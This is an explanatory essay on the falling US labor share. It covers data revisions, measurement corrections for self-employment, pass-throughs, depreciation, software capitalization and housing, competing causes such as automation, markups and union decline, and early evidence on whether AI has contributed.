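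Revisions of 0.4 to 0.6 points are large for this series. The share has fallen by an average of about 0.4 points a year since 2000, so a single revision can add or remove more than a year of the average decline. A large revision can still come after the second estimate, which is published a month after the first. For the second quarter of 2026, the second estimate changed the share by only 0.1 points, and the larger change came two months later.

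Revisions change the components even more. The bureau first reported that unit labor costs, or pay per unit of output, grew at an annual rate of 2.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025. It soon raised this to 4.4 percent, according to Trading Economics' *US Labor Costs Fall Unexpectedly in Q3*, and by September 2026 the figure was 2.1 percent. Anyone using the components to separate automation from inflation in that quarter would have had to change their answer twice.

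Most of the November revision seems to come from pay being higher than the earlier data showed. Extending the September figures with the third quarter's growth would put hourly pay about 2.9 percent above its level a year earlier. The productivity and unit labor costs published in November imply a rise of about 4.5 percent.

Revisions have changed the estimated speed of the labor share's decline more than its direction. In the November data, the share was below its level of a year earlier in each of the last five quarters. But the September data had implied a fall of about 3.5 percent over the year to the second quarter, and the November data cut that to 1.8 percent. A warning system that reacted to one quarter's record low would have mistaken that revision for a change in the economy, so it would be safer to wait for several quarters of decline that remain after the autumn revisions.

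## How much of the labor share's fall is an artifact of measurement?

Economists who have rechecked the US labor share attribute between about a third and all of its fall to measurement. Their estimates depend on which correction they make and which years they study. The drop since about 2000 has held up best, though one prominent paper disputes even that. An early warning system would have to deal with the same measurement problems, and AI is likely to make several of them worse.

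### Guessing what the self-employed earn from work

The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates how much of self-employed people's income is pay for work by assuming they earn the same average hourly pay as employees. *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin, 2013) compared this estimate with what unincorporated businesses actually earned. For 1987, the estimated labor income was 121 percent of the businesses' total income, which could be right only if their capital earned a negative return. The estimates implied negative returns from 1981 to 1991, but by 2012 the figure had dropped to 55 percent. The bureau's method therefore probably overstated the labor share in the 1980s, making the later fall look steeper than it was.

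Elsby and colleagues tried two other rules that the economist Irving Kravis had described in 1959. The rules differ in how they would treat the income of, say, a self-employed printer who makes $100,000 a year.

- If she works 1,500 hours and employees average $40 an hour, the bureau's rule counts $60,000 as labor income.
- If her presses are worth $300,000 and companies earn 10 percent on similar equipment, then $30,000 is capital income and the other $70,000 is labor income.
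- If labor receives 62 percent of income in the rest of the economy, $62,000 of hers is labor income.

Applied to all US businesses outside farming, the rules give quite different declines:

| Treatment of the self-employed | Average share, 1948–1987 | Average share, 2010–2012 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hourly pay as employees (official) | 64.6% | 58.3% | 6.4 |
| Same return on capital as companies | 62.9% | 59.3% | 3.6 |
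| Same labor share as the rest of the economy | 62.7% | 58.1% | 4.7 |
| Left out, so only employees count | 57.1% | 53.3% | 3.9 |

The alternative rules remove between 1.7 and 2.8 points of the 6.4-point fall, which Elsby and colleagues summarize as about a third. The last row is calculated without any assumption about the self-employed, and it still shows a fall of 3.9 points. The results of the three rules have also converged since the mid-1990s, so the choice between them matters a lot for the decline that began in the late 1980s but much less for the one after 2000.

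The official labor share can also understate most workers' losses. Elsby and colleagues estimate that the bottom 90 percent of employees received 75 percent of all employee pay in 1948 but only 54 percent in 2010. Employees' share of business income was about 57 percent in 1948 and 54 percent in 2011. Multiplying the two suggests that the bottom 90 percent's share of business income fell from roughly 43 percent to 29 percent. Rapid pay growth at the top offset most of that drop in the overall figure, so a correction that makes the overall decline smaller doesn't mean that most workers lost less.

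### Owners who call their pay profit

Owners who run their own companies can often choose whether to call their income salary or profit, and US tax law has changed which is taxed less. Since the Tax Reform Act of 1986, many have found it cheaper to run a pass-through business, which pays no corporate tax and whose owners pay personal income tax on its profit.

A hypothetical consultant's firm produces $2,000,000 of income in 2017. Her staff receive $800,000, depreciation and interest take $200,000, and she takes the remaining $1,000,000. The firm starts as an ordinary corporation, so it would pay 35 percent corporate tax on any profit it distributed, and she would pay 23.8 percent on the remainder as dividends, for a combined rate of about 50.5 percent. Her top tax rate on salary is 43.4 percent, so she takes the full $1,000,000 as salary. Together with her staff's pay, this makes the firm's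 labor share 90 percent.

She then turns the firm into an S corporation, a common type of pass-through. Her tax rate on profit is now 39.6 percent, lower than on salary because profit isn't subject to payroll taxes. She keeps a salary of $600,000 and calls the other $400,000 profit, which saves her $15,200 a year. The firm's labor share drops to 70 percent, although she does the same work and her clients need her as much as before. The law requires her to pay herself a reasonable salary, but the tax authorities rarely challenge the amount owners choose.

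In *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share*, Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2022) measured this relabeling with the tax records of 183,000 companies that became S corporations between 2000 and 2012. In the year of the switch, the companies' labor payments fell by about 2.3 percent of sales, and their profits rose to match. Automation is an unlikely explanation, because each company would have had to automate in the same year it changed its tax status. The effect was largest in small companies and absent in those with sales above $100 million. Adjusted for company size, the relabeled pay comes to 1.22 percent of S corporations' sales, or about $99 billion of their $8.12 trillion in sales in 2017. Adding it back raises the corporate sector's labor share from 57.9 to 58.8 percent.

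US statisticians place partnerships outside the corporate sector, and many law firms, consultancies and investment funds have chosen this form since 1986. These businesses spend heavily on people, so the corporate labor share falls when they leave the sector, even if nothing changes inside any company. Smith and colleagues added the growth in partnerships since 1986 back into the corporate figures, assuming that partners' income contains as much pay for work as the income of owners of similarly sized S corporations.

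With both corrections, the corporate labor share falls by 3.4 percentage points instead of 5.0, from 62.9 percent in 1978 to 59.5 percent in 2017. The corrections therefore remove about a third of the decline, or between a quarter and two fifths under other reasonable assumptions. The main doubt is whether the companies that switched are typical, since those that could relabel the most pay had the most to gain. All of the remaining decline came after the early 2000s.

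Congress can therefore change the measured labor share without changing anyone's job. It changed the incentives again in 2017, when it cut the corporate tax rate and gave pass-through owners a new deduction. If the share jumps or drops soon after a tax reform, analysts should check how owners are reporting their income before attributing the change to AI.

### Does the net share fall too?

When depreciation takes a larger part of a country's income, the gross labor share can fall without the net share falling. Suppose a country pays workers $57 of every $100 of income and loses $11 to depreciation. Its gross labor share is 57 percent and its net share is 57/89, or 64.0 percent. A generation later, it pays workers $54 of every $100 and loses $16 to depreciation, so its gross share is 54 percent and its net share is 54/84, or 64.3 percent. The gross share has fallen three points, but the net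 share has barely changed.

Something like this has happened in the United States, where depreciation has grown relative to income, but economists disagree about how much of the decline it explains. Koh and colleagues, in a paper discussed below, find no significant linear trend in the net share from 1947 to 2016. *Capitalization of Intellectual Property Products Does Not Explain the Decline* (Barkai, Nallareddy and Ogneva, 2025) finds that the net share has fallen in recent decades. Both findings can be true, because a single line fitted to the whole period can miss a late fall that follows a long flat or rising stretch.

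The net share is the better guide to who gets richer, because depreciation isn't income anyone can spend. The gross share is more useful for measuring leverage, because a company that replaces half its staff with short-lived machines needs fewer people whether the money it saves on wages goes to shareholders or to replacement machines.

### Counting software and research as investment

US statisticians once treated software and research much like electricity, as something businesses use up while making other things. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, began counting software as investment in 1999 and research and creative works in 2013, revising earlier years' figures each time. Together these assets are called intellectual property products.

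The labor share falls automatically when statisticians start counting software that a company writes for its own use as a product. Suppose a company has $100 million of income and pays its staff $60 million, including $5 million for programmers who write such software. Under the old treatment, its labor share is 60 percent. If statisticians count the software as a product worth $5 million, the company's income rises to $105 million. Its staff still receive $60 million, so the labor share falls to 57.1 percent. All of the extra $5 million counts as income from capital.

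Counting intellectual property products as investment would only shift the whole labor share series down if business spending on them had stayed constant relative to income, but that spending has grown. The change raised recorded business income by 0.9 percent in 1947 and by 4.7 percent in 2016. Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, conclude that this explains the entire decline. In the working-paper version, their measure of the labor share falls from about 52 percent in 1947 to about 49 percent in 2016. When they reverse the accounting change, the trend disappears and the share averages 52.6 percent.

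Koh and colleagues also question counting all income from software and research as capital income. Engineers and researchers often accept lower salaries in exchange for company shares, so part of the return on what they create is pay for their work. If capital were assigned about 38 percent of that return, matching its portion of research costs, the labor share would again have no trend. If all of the return were counted as labor income, the labor share would have risen.

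In a first reply, *The Decline of the Labor Share is not Explained by the Capitalization*, Barkai (2021) objected to fitting a single straight line to data that begin in 1929. Imagine a share that climbs slowly from 58 to 62 percent over 50 years, then drops to 57 percent in the next 20. A straight line fitted to all 70 years would rise by about one point, despite the five-point drop at the end. Barkai looked separately at the years since the early 1980s and found the decline under either accounting treatment.

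Barkai and colleagues later added that depreciation nearly cancels the effect of the accounting change on the net share. Software and research lose value quickly, so most new spending on them only replaces what has become obsolete. We can check this with Koh and colleagues' published figures for private businesses. The shares below count employees only, so the long movement of farmers and shopkeepers into paid jobs pushes every share upward.

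| Employees' share of private business income | 1947 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross, with software and research as expenses | 51.5% | 52.2% |
| Gross, with software and research as investment | 51.1% | 49.8% |
| Net, with software and research as expenses | 55.8% | 58.8% |
| Net, with software and research as investment | 55.6% | 58.4% |

As Koh and colleagues argue, the accounting change turns a small rise in the gross share into a small fall. It barely changes the net share, because depreciation offset 87 percent of business spending on these products in 2016. But comparing two years so far apart can't show whether the share fell after 2000, the period that matters most here.

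Koh and colleagues seem right that the slow decline in the second half of the last century is an artifact of accounting, and Barkai and colleagues seem right that the more recent drop is real. Smith and colleagues agree that the accounting change flattens the decline before 2000 but leaves a substantial one afterward. Elsby and colleagues found a decline even in data from before the 2013 revision, when research was still counted as an expense, which is evidence against the stronger claim that accounting explains the whole decline. Who earns the return on software and research is still an open question, because no statistical office observes it.

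### Housing, starting years and other countries

Housing produces a lot of income, including the rent that homeowners are assumed to pay themselves, but requires almost no labor. *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-Housing) Labor Share* (Gutiérrez and Piton, 2020) finds that, in the countries it studies, labor receives about 6 percent of the income from housing that companies own, compared with about 66 percent in the rest of the corporate sector. If housing grew from 10 to 16 percent of an economy with those labor shares, the overall labor share would fall from 60.0 to 56.4 percent, even though the share within each sector stayed the same.

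The example is close to what happened in the United States. Cette, Koehl and Philippon (2019) report in *Labor Shares in Some Advanced Economies* that real estate grew from about 10 to about 16 percent of US output between 1949 and 2017, and they cite Matthew Rognlie's 2015 finding that housing accounts for much of the rise in capital's share of US income. The bureau's nonfarm business series leaves out the rent that homeowners pay themselves, so this problem mainly affects figures for the whole economy. A fall in the labor share caused by rising rents is not evidence that employers need people less, though expensive housing may still weaken workers by making it harder for them to go without pay.

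The choice of starting year can also make the labor share appear to fall. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, pay in much of Europe kept growing faster than productivity, and the labor share became unusually high. It fell back in the 1980s as unemployment grew. A study that begins between 1975 and 1985 counts this return to normal as a decline. Over a longer period, Cette and colleagues find almost no change in Germany, where the share was 69.2 percent in 1970 and 68.5 percent in 2015.

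These problems affect the best-known claim about other countries, Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman's 2014 argument that the labor share had fallen around the world since the 1970s. They relied mainly on data for corporations, which most economists believed to exclude both housing and the self-employed. Gutiérrez and Piton showed that this is true in the United States but not in most other countries. Homes make up 16 percent of corporations' fixed assets in the European Union and 30 percent in France, compared with 1 percent in the United States. In Italy, self-employed people work up to 15 percent of the hours in the corporate sector, but their labor income is recorded as profit.

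Gutiérrez and Piton built a series for each country that leaves out real estate and adds an estimate for the self-employed. In these series, the labor share of business income fell between 1970 and 2015 by 7.4 points in the United States, 1.8 in France and 12.1 in Canada, where the data end in 2014. It rose by 2.5 points in Germany, 3.3 in Italy, 4.4 in Japan and 5.2 in the United Kingdom. For advanced economies other than the United States, the corporate data that Karabarbounis and Neiman used show a fall of 8.6 points from 1975 to 2012, but the corrected series shows a rise of 0.4 points from 1970 to 2015.

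This correction also has weaknesses. Gutiérrez and Piton assume that the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees, the assumption that misled US statisticians in the 1980s. Their estimates of how much self-employment distorts the corporate figures in the affected countries of western Europe also vary by method. One method adds 1.2 points to the change in the labor share since 1995, and another adds 4.2. A moderate decline in some European countries therefore remains possible, though a general decline of the size first reported looks unlikely.

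The US decline remains after the same adjustments. When Cette and colleagues leave out real estate and adjust for self-employment, the US labor share stays near 70 percent from the late 1940s until about 2000, then drops by five or six points by 2015. The same measure for the euro area shows no trend.

### Why the corrections can't be added up

Elsby and colleagues attribute a third of the labor share's fall in nonfarm businesses up to 2012 to self-employment. Smith and colleagues attribute a third of the fall in corporations from 1978 to 2017 to pass-through businesses, and Koh and colleagues attribute all of the fall in the whole economy since the 1940s to software and research. These fractions total 167 percent, but they can't be added, partly because they refer to different declines.

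Some of the corrections also overlap because they adjust the same dollars. Partners in a law firm are self-employed, so if a partner makes $1,000,000, the official series counts the partner's hours at an average employee's hourly pay as labor income and the rest as capital income. A better rule for the self-employed would move some of the rest back to labor, and a separate correction for partnerships would then move the same money again. The corrections for depreciation and intellectual property overlap even more. Koh and colleagues find that the gross and net shares have different trends only because statisticians now count software and research as investment. Switching to the net share therefore already removes most of the effect of that accounting change, so it can't be subtracted again.

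The effects of corrections don't simply add up, even when the corrections apply to entirely different dollars, because some change total income as well as labor income. Smith and colleagues' two corrections raise the 2017 labor share by 0.89 and 0.79 points when applied separately, but by 1.60 points when applied together, slightly less than their sum of 1.68.

In *Labor's Share of Income Little Changed Since 1948*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Sherk (2016) went further and attributed the entire US decline to self-employment and depreciation combined. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the recent fall in the net share that Barkai and colleagues found.

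By the mid-2010s, the US labor share had probably fallen three to six points from its pre-2000 level for reasons other than measurement. The lower estimate comes from Smith and colleagues and the upper from Cette and colleagues. None of these studies makes every correction at once, so a combined estimate could be smaller. Their data also end in 2018 or earlier, before companies widely used generative AI, so they can't show how much of the latest drop in the official series is real.

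### How AI changes each problem

National accounts can record the same loss of jobs in several ways, depending on how a company gets its AI. For example, suppose an insurer with $100 million of income pays its staff $60 million. It then replaces employees who cost $10 million a year with AI that costs $6 million a year.

National accountants treat a subscription to an AI service like office rent, as a purchase that the business uses up in production, so subscribing reduces the insurer's recorded income. If the insurer instead buys computers and runs a free model on them, the computers count as investment and its recorded income stays the same. If it pays its own programmers to build the system, their pay counts as labor income and the software counts as an additional product, which the table values at what the programmers cost.

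| How the insurer gets its AI | Recorded income | Pay | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100 million | $60 million | 60.0% |
| Subscribes to a service | $94 million | $50 million | 53.2% |
| Buys computers | $100 million | $50 million | 50.0% |
| Builds its own system | $106 million | $56 million | 52.8% |

In each case the insurer needs the same employees less. The subscription appears to do the least damage because $6 million of income has moved to the AI supplier. If the supplier is in the same country and pays $1 million of that to its own staff, the two companies together have $100 million of income and $51 million of pay, for a labor share of 51 percent. If the supplier is abroad, the national figures exclude the $6 million and show only the insurer's 53.2 percent. A country that imports most of its AI could therefore get a weaker warning than the United States from the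 same loss of work.

Building AI can also lower the labor share before anyone uses it to replace workers. A model that a company trains for its own use fits the accounting rules for software or research, so spending on it should count as investment. Suppose an economy has $100 of income, including $54 of pay. If AI companies then add $2 of this investment, $0.50 of which pays their researchers, the labor share falls from 54.0 to 53.4 percent even though no employer has replaced anybody. During an investment boom, such a drop reflects how much companies are investing in AI more than how far AI has reduced the need for people.

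Measurement errors can also understate the fall. Companies don't sell the software they write for themselves, so the Bureau of Economic Analysis has no price for it. According to Koh and colleagues, the agency estimates the labor that goes into this software from the number of programmers and their wages, assuming they spend about half their time on it. If AI lets a company write as much software as before with half the programmers, this method would record much less new software. Recorded income would fall along with pay, and the measured labor share would drop less than it should. The estimate is thus least reliable in programming, where AI may replace a lot of work early.

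Depreciation also matters more, because AI chips and models can lose their value much faster than buildings do. If businesses in the economy with $54 of pay and $16 of depreciation replace $10 of pay with chips that lose $10 of value every year, pay falls to $44 and depreciation rises to $26. The gross labor share falls ten points, from 54 to 44 percent, while the net share falls less than five, from 64.3 to 59.5 percent. Anyone who relied on the net share would miss more than half of the shift from people to machines.

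The net share also depends on depreciation, which nobody can observe. Software and research lose value when something better appears, rather than wearing out physically as a server does, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis has to estimate this loss with an economic model. If the true depreciation in the first of these economies were $20 instead of $16, its net labor share would be 67.5 percent instead of 64.3. The net share can also dip for a while in a boom, even if workers' position hasn't changed, because depreciation takes time to catch up with a sudden jump in spending. In 2016, depreciation largely offset new spending on software and research because that spending had been building up for decades.

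AI could make it even harder to divide self-employed people's income between labor and capital. Imagine a designer who leaves her job and, with the help of AI, serves as many clients as a small agency. She makes $300,000, but if the official series values her hours at an average employee's pay, it might count only $90,000 as labor income and the other $210,000 as capital income. Some of that $210,000 may really be a return on AI, but some may reflect her own skill and her clients' preference for working with her. If she incorporates, taxes will influence how much of her income she calls salary. More people working this way would lower the official labor share by an amount that has little to do with how replaceable they are.

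Pay in company shares could distort the figures in either direction. US accounts try to count gains from one kind of stock option as pay when employees use it to buy shares. They leave out gains from incentive stock options, which are taxed as capital gains if employees meet certain conditions. An AI researcher with a $300,000 salary and a $700,000 option gain might therefore have recorded pay of $1,000,000 or $300,000, depending on the type of option.

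Stock options probably caused a large swing in the labor share between 1998 and 2003, when employees' share of US business income rose and then fell. Elsby and colleagues trace about half of this movement to a few industries in technology and investment banking, where options were common. If AI companies' share prices soar, the gains employees make by cashing in their options could keep the labor share up while employers need fewer people elsewhere. A crash would then remove those gains from recorded pay, and the labor share could drop sharply just as companies were cutting back on AI.

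## Why did the labor share fall, and has AI contributed yet?

Most of the fall in the US labor share happened before companies began using generative AI. Economists blame cheaper machines, automation, dominant companies, weaker unions and foreign competition, but they disagree about how much each contributed. AI has probably added little to the national decline so far. A few recent studies link AI to lower labor shares in particular industries or regions, though other changes could explain much of these links.

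### Cheaper machines and automation

Karabarbounis and Neiman argued in 2014 that the labor share was falling worldwide, and they attributed about half of the decline to cheaper capital goods. The price of investment goods such as computers and machinery had fallen by about 25 percent relative to other prices. They estimated that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor was 1.25, which means that a 10 percent fall in the price of capital relative to labor leads companies to use about 12.5 percent more capital per worker. Capital's income then rises by roughly 2.5 percent relative to labor's.

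Grossman and Oberfield (2022) review this research in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* and are skeptical. Most other studies put the elasticity below one. If it were 0.7, the same fall in price would lead companies to use only 7 percent more capital per worker, and the labor share would rise. Investment goods also became cheaper between the 1950s and the 1970s, though more slowly, while the labor share stayed stable. But Joachim Hubmer found in 2020 that the labor share fell more in industries that rely heavily on equipment, which had become cheaper, than in those that rely on buildings, which had not.

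In the task model, automation lowers the labor share whatever the elasticity, and studies of robots fit this prediction. Danish firms that adopted robots increased their sales and their wage bills, but sales grew more, so workers received a smaller share of sales. In Germany, areas more exposed to robots lost no jobs overall, but their labor share fell relative to other areas. Employment figures alone would not have shown the change in either country.

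Automation's effect on whole economies is harder to estimate. David Autor and Anna Salomons estimated in 2018 that it cut the average labor share in 19 rich countries by about 7 percentage points between 1970 and 2007, from 67 percent. They had no direct measure of automation, so they used the productivity growth each industry shared across countries as a proxy. Their estimate is hard to reconcile with Gutiérrez and Piton's corrected figures, in which the labor share outside the United States barely changed. Either the estimate is too high or something else raised the share by nearly as much.

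### Large companies and higher markups

The labor share can fall even if most businesses pay workers as large a share as before. For example, suppose two factories each produce $100 of output and pay their workers $60. One then automates, grows to $300 of output and pays its workers $120, while the other shrinks to $50 and pays $31. The smaller factory's labor share rises from 60 to 62 percent, but the combined share of the two factories falls from 60 to 43 percent.

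Matthias Kehrig and Nicolas Vincent found that in US manufacturing between 1967 and 2012, the labor share rose in the median plant, and the overall decline came from plants whose labor share fell as they grew. David Autor and four colleagues (2020) found that the labor share fell more in industries where a few "superstar firms" gained market share. These industries also had faster productivity growth and more patents, which suggests that the leading firms grew partly by being better at what they do. New technology may have helped these firms in particular, because automating often has a large upfront cost that only a big firm can recover. Joachim Hubmer and Pascual Restrepo built a model in which large firms automate for this reason while the typical firm keeps its older methods.

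Other economists think the leading firms mainly raised their markups. For a firm that maximizes profit, the connection is simple:

labor share = (percentage rise in output from 1 percent more labor) ÷ markup

In a 2020 paper, Barkai inferred that the average markup rose from 1.02 in 1984 to 1.19 in 2014. If 1 percent more labor raises output by 0.7 percent, that increase lowers the labor share from about 69 percent to about 59 percent. Barkai used interest rates, returns on shares and depreciation to estimate how much owners needed to earn on their capital, and counted the remaining income as pure profit. Pure profit's share of income rose by 13.5 percentage points over those three decades, while capital's own share fell along with labor's. This is evidence against the cheap-capital explanation, which implies that capital's share would rise.

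But Barkai's result depends heavily on interest rates. Karabarbounis and Neiman replied that the same method gives higher profits for the years before the late 1970s than for today, which doesn't fit steadily growing market power. If official statistics also miss some investment in software, brands or know-how, part of what looks like pure profit is a return on capital.

Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger used companies' accounts instead and estimated that the average markup rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016. By the formula above, that would cut the labor share by a quarter if nothing else changed, far more than it actually fell. When James Traina added marketing and management to companies' costs, he found that markups rose much less. Grossman and Oberfield point out that if large firms adopt labor-saving technology that small firms don't, De Loecker and colleagues' method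 can record higher markups at the large firms even if their markups haven't changed.

### Weaker workers and foreign competition

Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers (2020) argue that the labor share fell because workers lost the power to claim part of their employers' profits. About a third of private-sector workers belonged to a union in the 1950s, but by 2019 6 percent did. They found that the labor share was higher in states and industries where workers earned more than they could have earned elsewhere. If they are right, this loss of leverage lowered the labor share whether or not machines could replace workers.

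According to research described by ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, manufacturers paid production workers their full competitive value in 1972 but about half of it by 2014, although the researchers also found signs of technological change. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* attributes slow wage growth to deliberate policy choices and little of it to technology.

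Technology may itself have weakened unions, for example by reducing demand for the workers they organize. There is little evidence that employers face less competition for staff than they used to, and several studies find that local labor markets have become less concentrated over the past few decades.

Workers can also lose bargaining power when they change jobs less often. *Capitalists of the World Aren't Uniting Against Workers* (Lincicome, 2026) cites a paper by Byunghee Choi and Choongryul Yang that attributes 45 percent of the fall in the labor share between the late 1990s and 2019 to companies hiring and firing less. Choi and Yang think regulation and the rising cost of health insurance made companies reluctant to change their headcount, which reduced competition for workers.

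The evidence on trade is mixed. Elsby and colleagues found that the labor share fell more between 1993 and 2010 in US industries that faced more import competition, perhaps because companies moved their most labor-intensive work abroad. But Autor and colleagues found that it fell no more in the manufacturing industries most exposed to Chinese imports than in other manufacturing industries.

### Why the explanations add up to too much

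Cheaper capital supposedly explains half of the global decline in the labor share, and less hiring and firing supposedly explains 45 percent of the US decline since the late 1990s. Andrew Glover and Jacob Short attribute 59 percent of the US decline since 1980 to an aging workforce, because older workers change jobs less and so are paid a smaller share of what they produce. Barkai thinks growing market concentration could account for most of the US decline. Grossman and Oberfield calculate that the published explanations together account for three or four times the actual fall.

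Explanations for the fall in the labor share overlap, partly because one event can have several effects. Cheaper computers might let companies replace clerks, help the largest companies grow and weaken the clerks' union. Researchers studying automation, markups and unions would then each attribute some of the same decline to the cause they study. Grossman and Oberfield suggest that technology and market power might well both be responsible. They also suspect that economists looking for causes of the decline neglected changes that raised the labor share.

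Comparing industries can also mislead. Suppose banking and catering are the same size, and a new technology would lower the labor share by 6 points in banking and 2 points in catering if wages stayed the same. The technology also makes the economy more productive, so wages rise everywhere. With an elasticity of substitution below one, higher wages raise the labor share, here by 4 points in both industries. The labor share ends up 2 points lower in banking and 2 points higher in catering, so the overall share hasn't changed. But a researcher who sees that banking was three times as exposed as catering, and that its labor share fell by 4 points relative to catering's, would infer an average fall of 4 points. Comparing industries can show where a technology has an effect, but not how much it changes the national labor share.

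Grossman and Oberfield doubt the labor share will fall to zero. It stayed fairly stable for over a century despite many shocks, which suggests something tends to restore it. When capital takes an unusually large share of income, for example, inventors gain more from finding ways to use less capital. New tasks for people can also help restore labor's share, unless AI can do most of them as soon as they appear.

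### The fall since the pandemic

The labor share was fairly stable in the 2010s. The Boston Fed's *Productivity Improvements and Markup Normalization Can Support Further Wage Gains* took this as a sign that some causes of the earlier decline had largely run their course. The share fell again after the pandemic, by 1.6 points according to the New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026). In that study, Richard Audoly and three colleagues examined whether the new fall differed from earlier ones.

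The economists first traced the labor share through five business cycles since 1979. Before 2000, it usually rose in a recession, fell during the recovery and rose again late in the expansion. After the recessions of 2001 and 2007–2009, it fell more steeply and never properly recovered. Since 2019 it has looked more like the older pattern, rising sharply, falling modestly and then staying flat. Judging by past cycles, they think the share would rise again only after a longer expansion.

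They then asked whether the economy had shifted toward industries that pay workers a smaller share. They measured the size of any shift by adding up the absolute changes in fourteen sectors' shares of output. This index jumped when the pandemic began but soon fell back, whereas it kept rising after the start of the two earlier episodes they examined, 1999–2004 and 2007–2012.

A large shift doesn't necessarily lower the labor share, so the economists also split the change into two parts. The national labor share is the sum of w × s across industries, where w is an industry's fraction of total output and s is the fraction of its own output that it pays to workers. The within-industry part comes from changes in s, and the between-industry part comes from changes in w. Suppose hospitals and factories each produce half of output and have labor shares of 80 and 40 percent, so the overall share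 is 60 percent. If both labor shares fall by 2 percentage points, the overall share falls to 58 percent, and the whole change is within industries. If neither labor share changes but factories grow to 55 percent of output, the overall share also falls to 58 percent, but the whole change is between industries.

The New York Fed economists applied this method to wages and salaries, leaving out benefits. In all three periods, including 2019–2024, the fall came entirely from changes within industries. Audoly told S&P Global (Scheid) that the share seemed to be coming down "across all industries". The economists conclude that the latest fall follows the same cyclical pattern as earlier ones and has the same within-industry sources.

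This makes a sudden break in 2019 less likely, but it is weak evidence about causes. If a retailer with few staff takes customers from one with many, the method counts the resulting fall in the labor share as a change within retail. Superstar firms, higher markups, older automation and AI could all produce the same result. The comparison of cycles is reassuring only if the share eventually recovers, as it did before 2000, and in late 2026 it was still falling.

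The Boston Fed's *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (2026), by Vaishali Garga and Giovanni Olivei, tests whether technology and market power contributed to the decline between 2019 and 2025. It finds that the decline was broad across industries and that technology played some role. Garga and Olivei found less evidence that market power had increased independently, but they think technology may have given some firms more of it. Technology here includes more than AI, so their result is compatible with AI having had no effect.

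### Has AI lowered the labor share yet?

The most direct US evidence comes from Johnston and Makridis's *AI, Output, and Employment* (2026). They used the jobs people did before the pandemic to estimate how exposed each industry in each state was to AI. The oil industry in Texas, for example, employs a different mix of programmers and other staff than the oil industry in Oklahoma. They then compared changes in output, employment and pay between 2017 and 2024 in places with more and less exposure.

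In an article about their study, Makridis and Johnston report that one standard deviation more exposure to AI, a typical difference between the places they compared, raised output by about 10 percent and the total wage bill by 4.8 percent by 2024. If an industry produces $100 and pays workers $60, its output would rise to $110 and its wage bill to $62.88, so workers would receive about 29 cents of each extra dollar. The labor share would fall from 60 to 57.2 percent, a drop of about 5 percent, or 2.8 percentage points. Makridis and Johnston describe the drop as five percentage points, which doesn't match their figures. The working paper's abstract gives a smaller rise in output, 7 percent, and with the same growth in the wage bill, the labor share would fall by only 1.2 points.

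The timing casts doubt on AI as the cause. The effects began in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and Makridis and Johnston attribute this early start to business tools such as GitHub Copilot. But few companies can have relied on such tools then. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that only 18 percent of US firms used AI in any business function even between November 2025 and January 2026. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* points out that jobs exposed to AI may also differ from other jobs in how well they suit remote work or how much employers overhired during the pandemic. Comparing the same industry across states controls for nationwide booms, but states with an industry's head offices and programmers may still have grown faster for reasons other than AI.

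Measuring actual use of AI hasn't settled whether it has contributed to the fall. In *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, Makridis, Highfill and Samuels found stronger output growth after 2020 where more workers said they used AI. The pattern disappeared when they used a Census Bureau survey that measures AI use only by industry, and they call their results descriptive, not causal.

*Unslicing the pie* (Minniti, Prettner and Venturini, 2024) compares European regions by how many AI patents they produce. According to a column on this research, Naked Capitalism's *AI and the Distribution of Income Between Capital and Labour* (2026), doubling a region's AI patent intensity was associated with a labor share 0.5 to 1.6 points lower between 2000 and 2017. But patents show where companies invent AI, not where they use it to replace people. Regions with many patents also do more research, which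 lowers the measured labor share for accounting reasons alone.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations using records of what people do with Anthropic's AI model Claude. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7 percent lower in occupations that used Claude heavily, but employment didn't change. That pattern would fit a loss of leverage in which AI let employers hold down pay without replacing anyone. However, the effect was largest among low-paid service workers and absent among top earners, which is odd for a technology that firms use most in finance and professional services. Even if the estimate is right, the lost pay comes to $28 billion a year, or less than 0.1 percent of US GDP, while the labor share has fallen by 1.6 points since the pandemic.

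Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the causes of the labor share's record low largely predate AI. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), he attributes the productivity gains behind it to a decade of ordinary automation, investment and more cautious hiring after the pandemic. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve Board economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), concludes that AI's effects on jobs and productivity still appear small and that most firms use it little or not at all. The NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* summarizes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. In it, 69 percent of firms had adopted AI, but the executives also reported small effects.

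Daco thinks AI has already made the economy more concentrated, which could lower the labor share without any company replacing workers. The boom in data centers has a smaller direct effect on the labor share than you might expect from its size. Net US imports of large computers, including AI servers, reached an annual rate of $450 billion in mid-2026, up from about $50 billion through 2023. An imported server adds nothing to GDP when a company buys it, so the purchase itself doesn't change the labor share, though the income the server later earns can.

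### What would AI's effect look like?

If AI were the main cause, the labor share should fall most where AI can do the most work. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) gives average exposure scores of 0.58 for finance and insurance, about 0.55 for professional services and for information, and only 0.24 for hotels and restaurants. A decline across nearly all industries, like the one since 2019, doesn't fit this pattern well. The older causes should leave different traces:

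| Cause | Where the labor share falls most | What changes in firms |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Finance, professional services, information | Fewer hours per unit of output after a firm adopts AI |
| Robots and older machines | Manufacturing | Fewer hours per unit of output after a firm installs machines |
| Superstar firms | Industries where a few firms gain market share | Low-labor firms grow, while the typical firm changes little |
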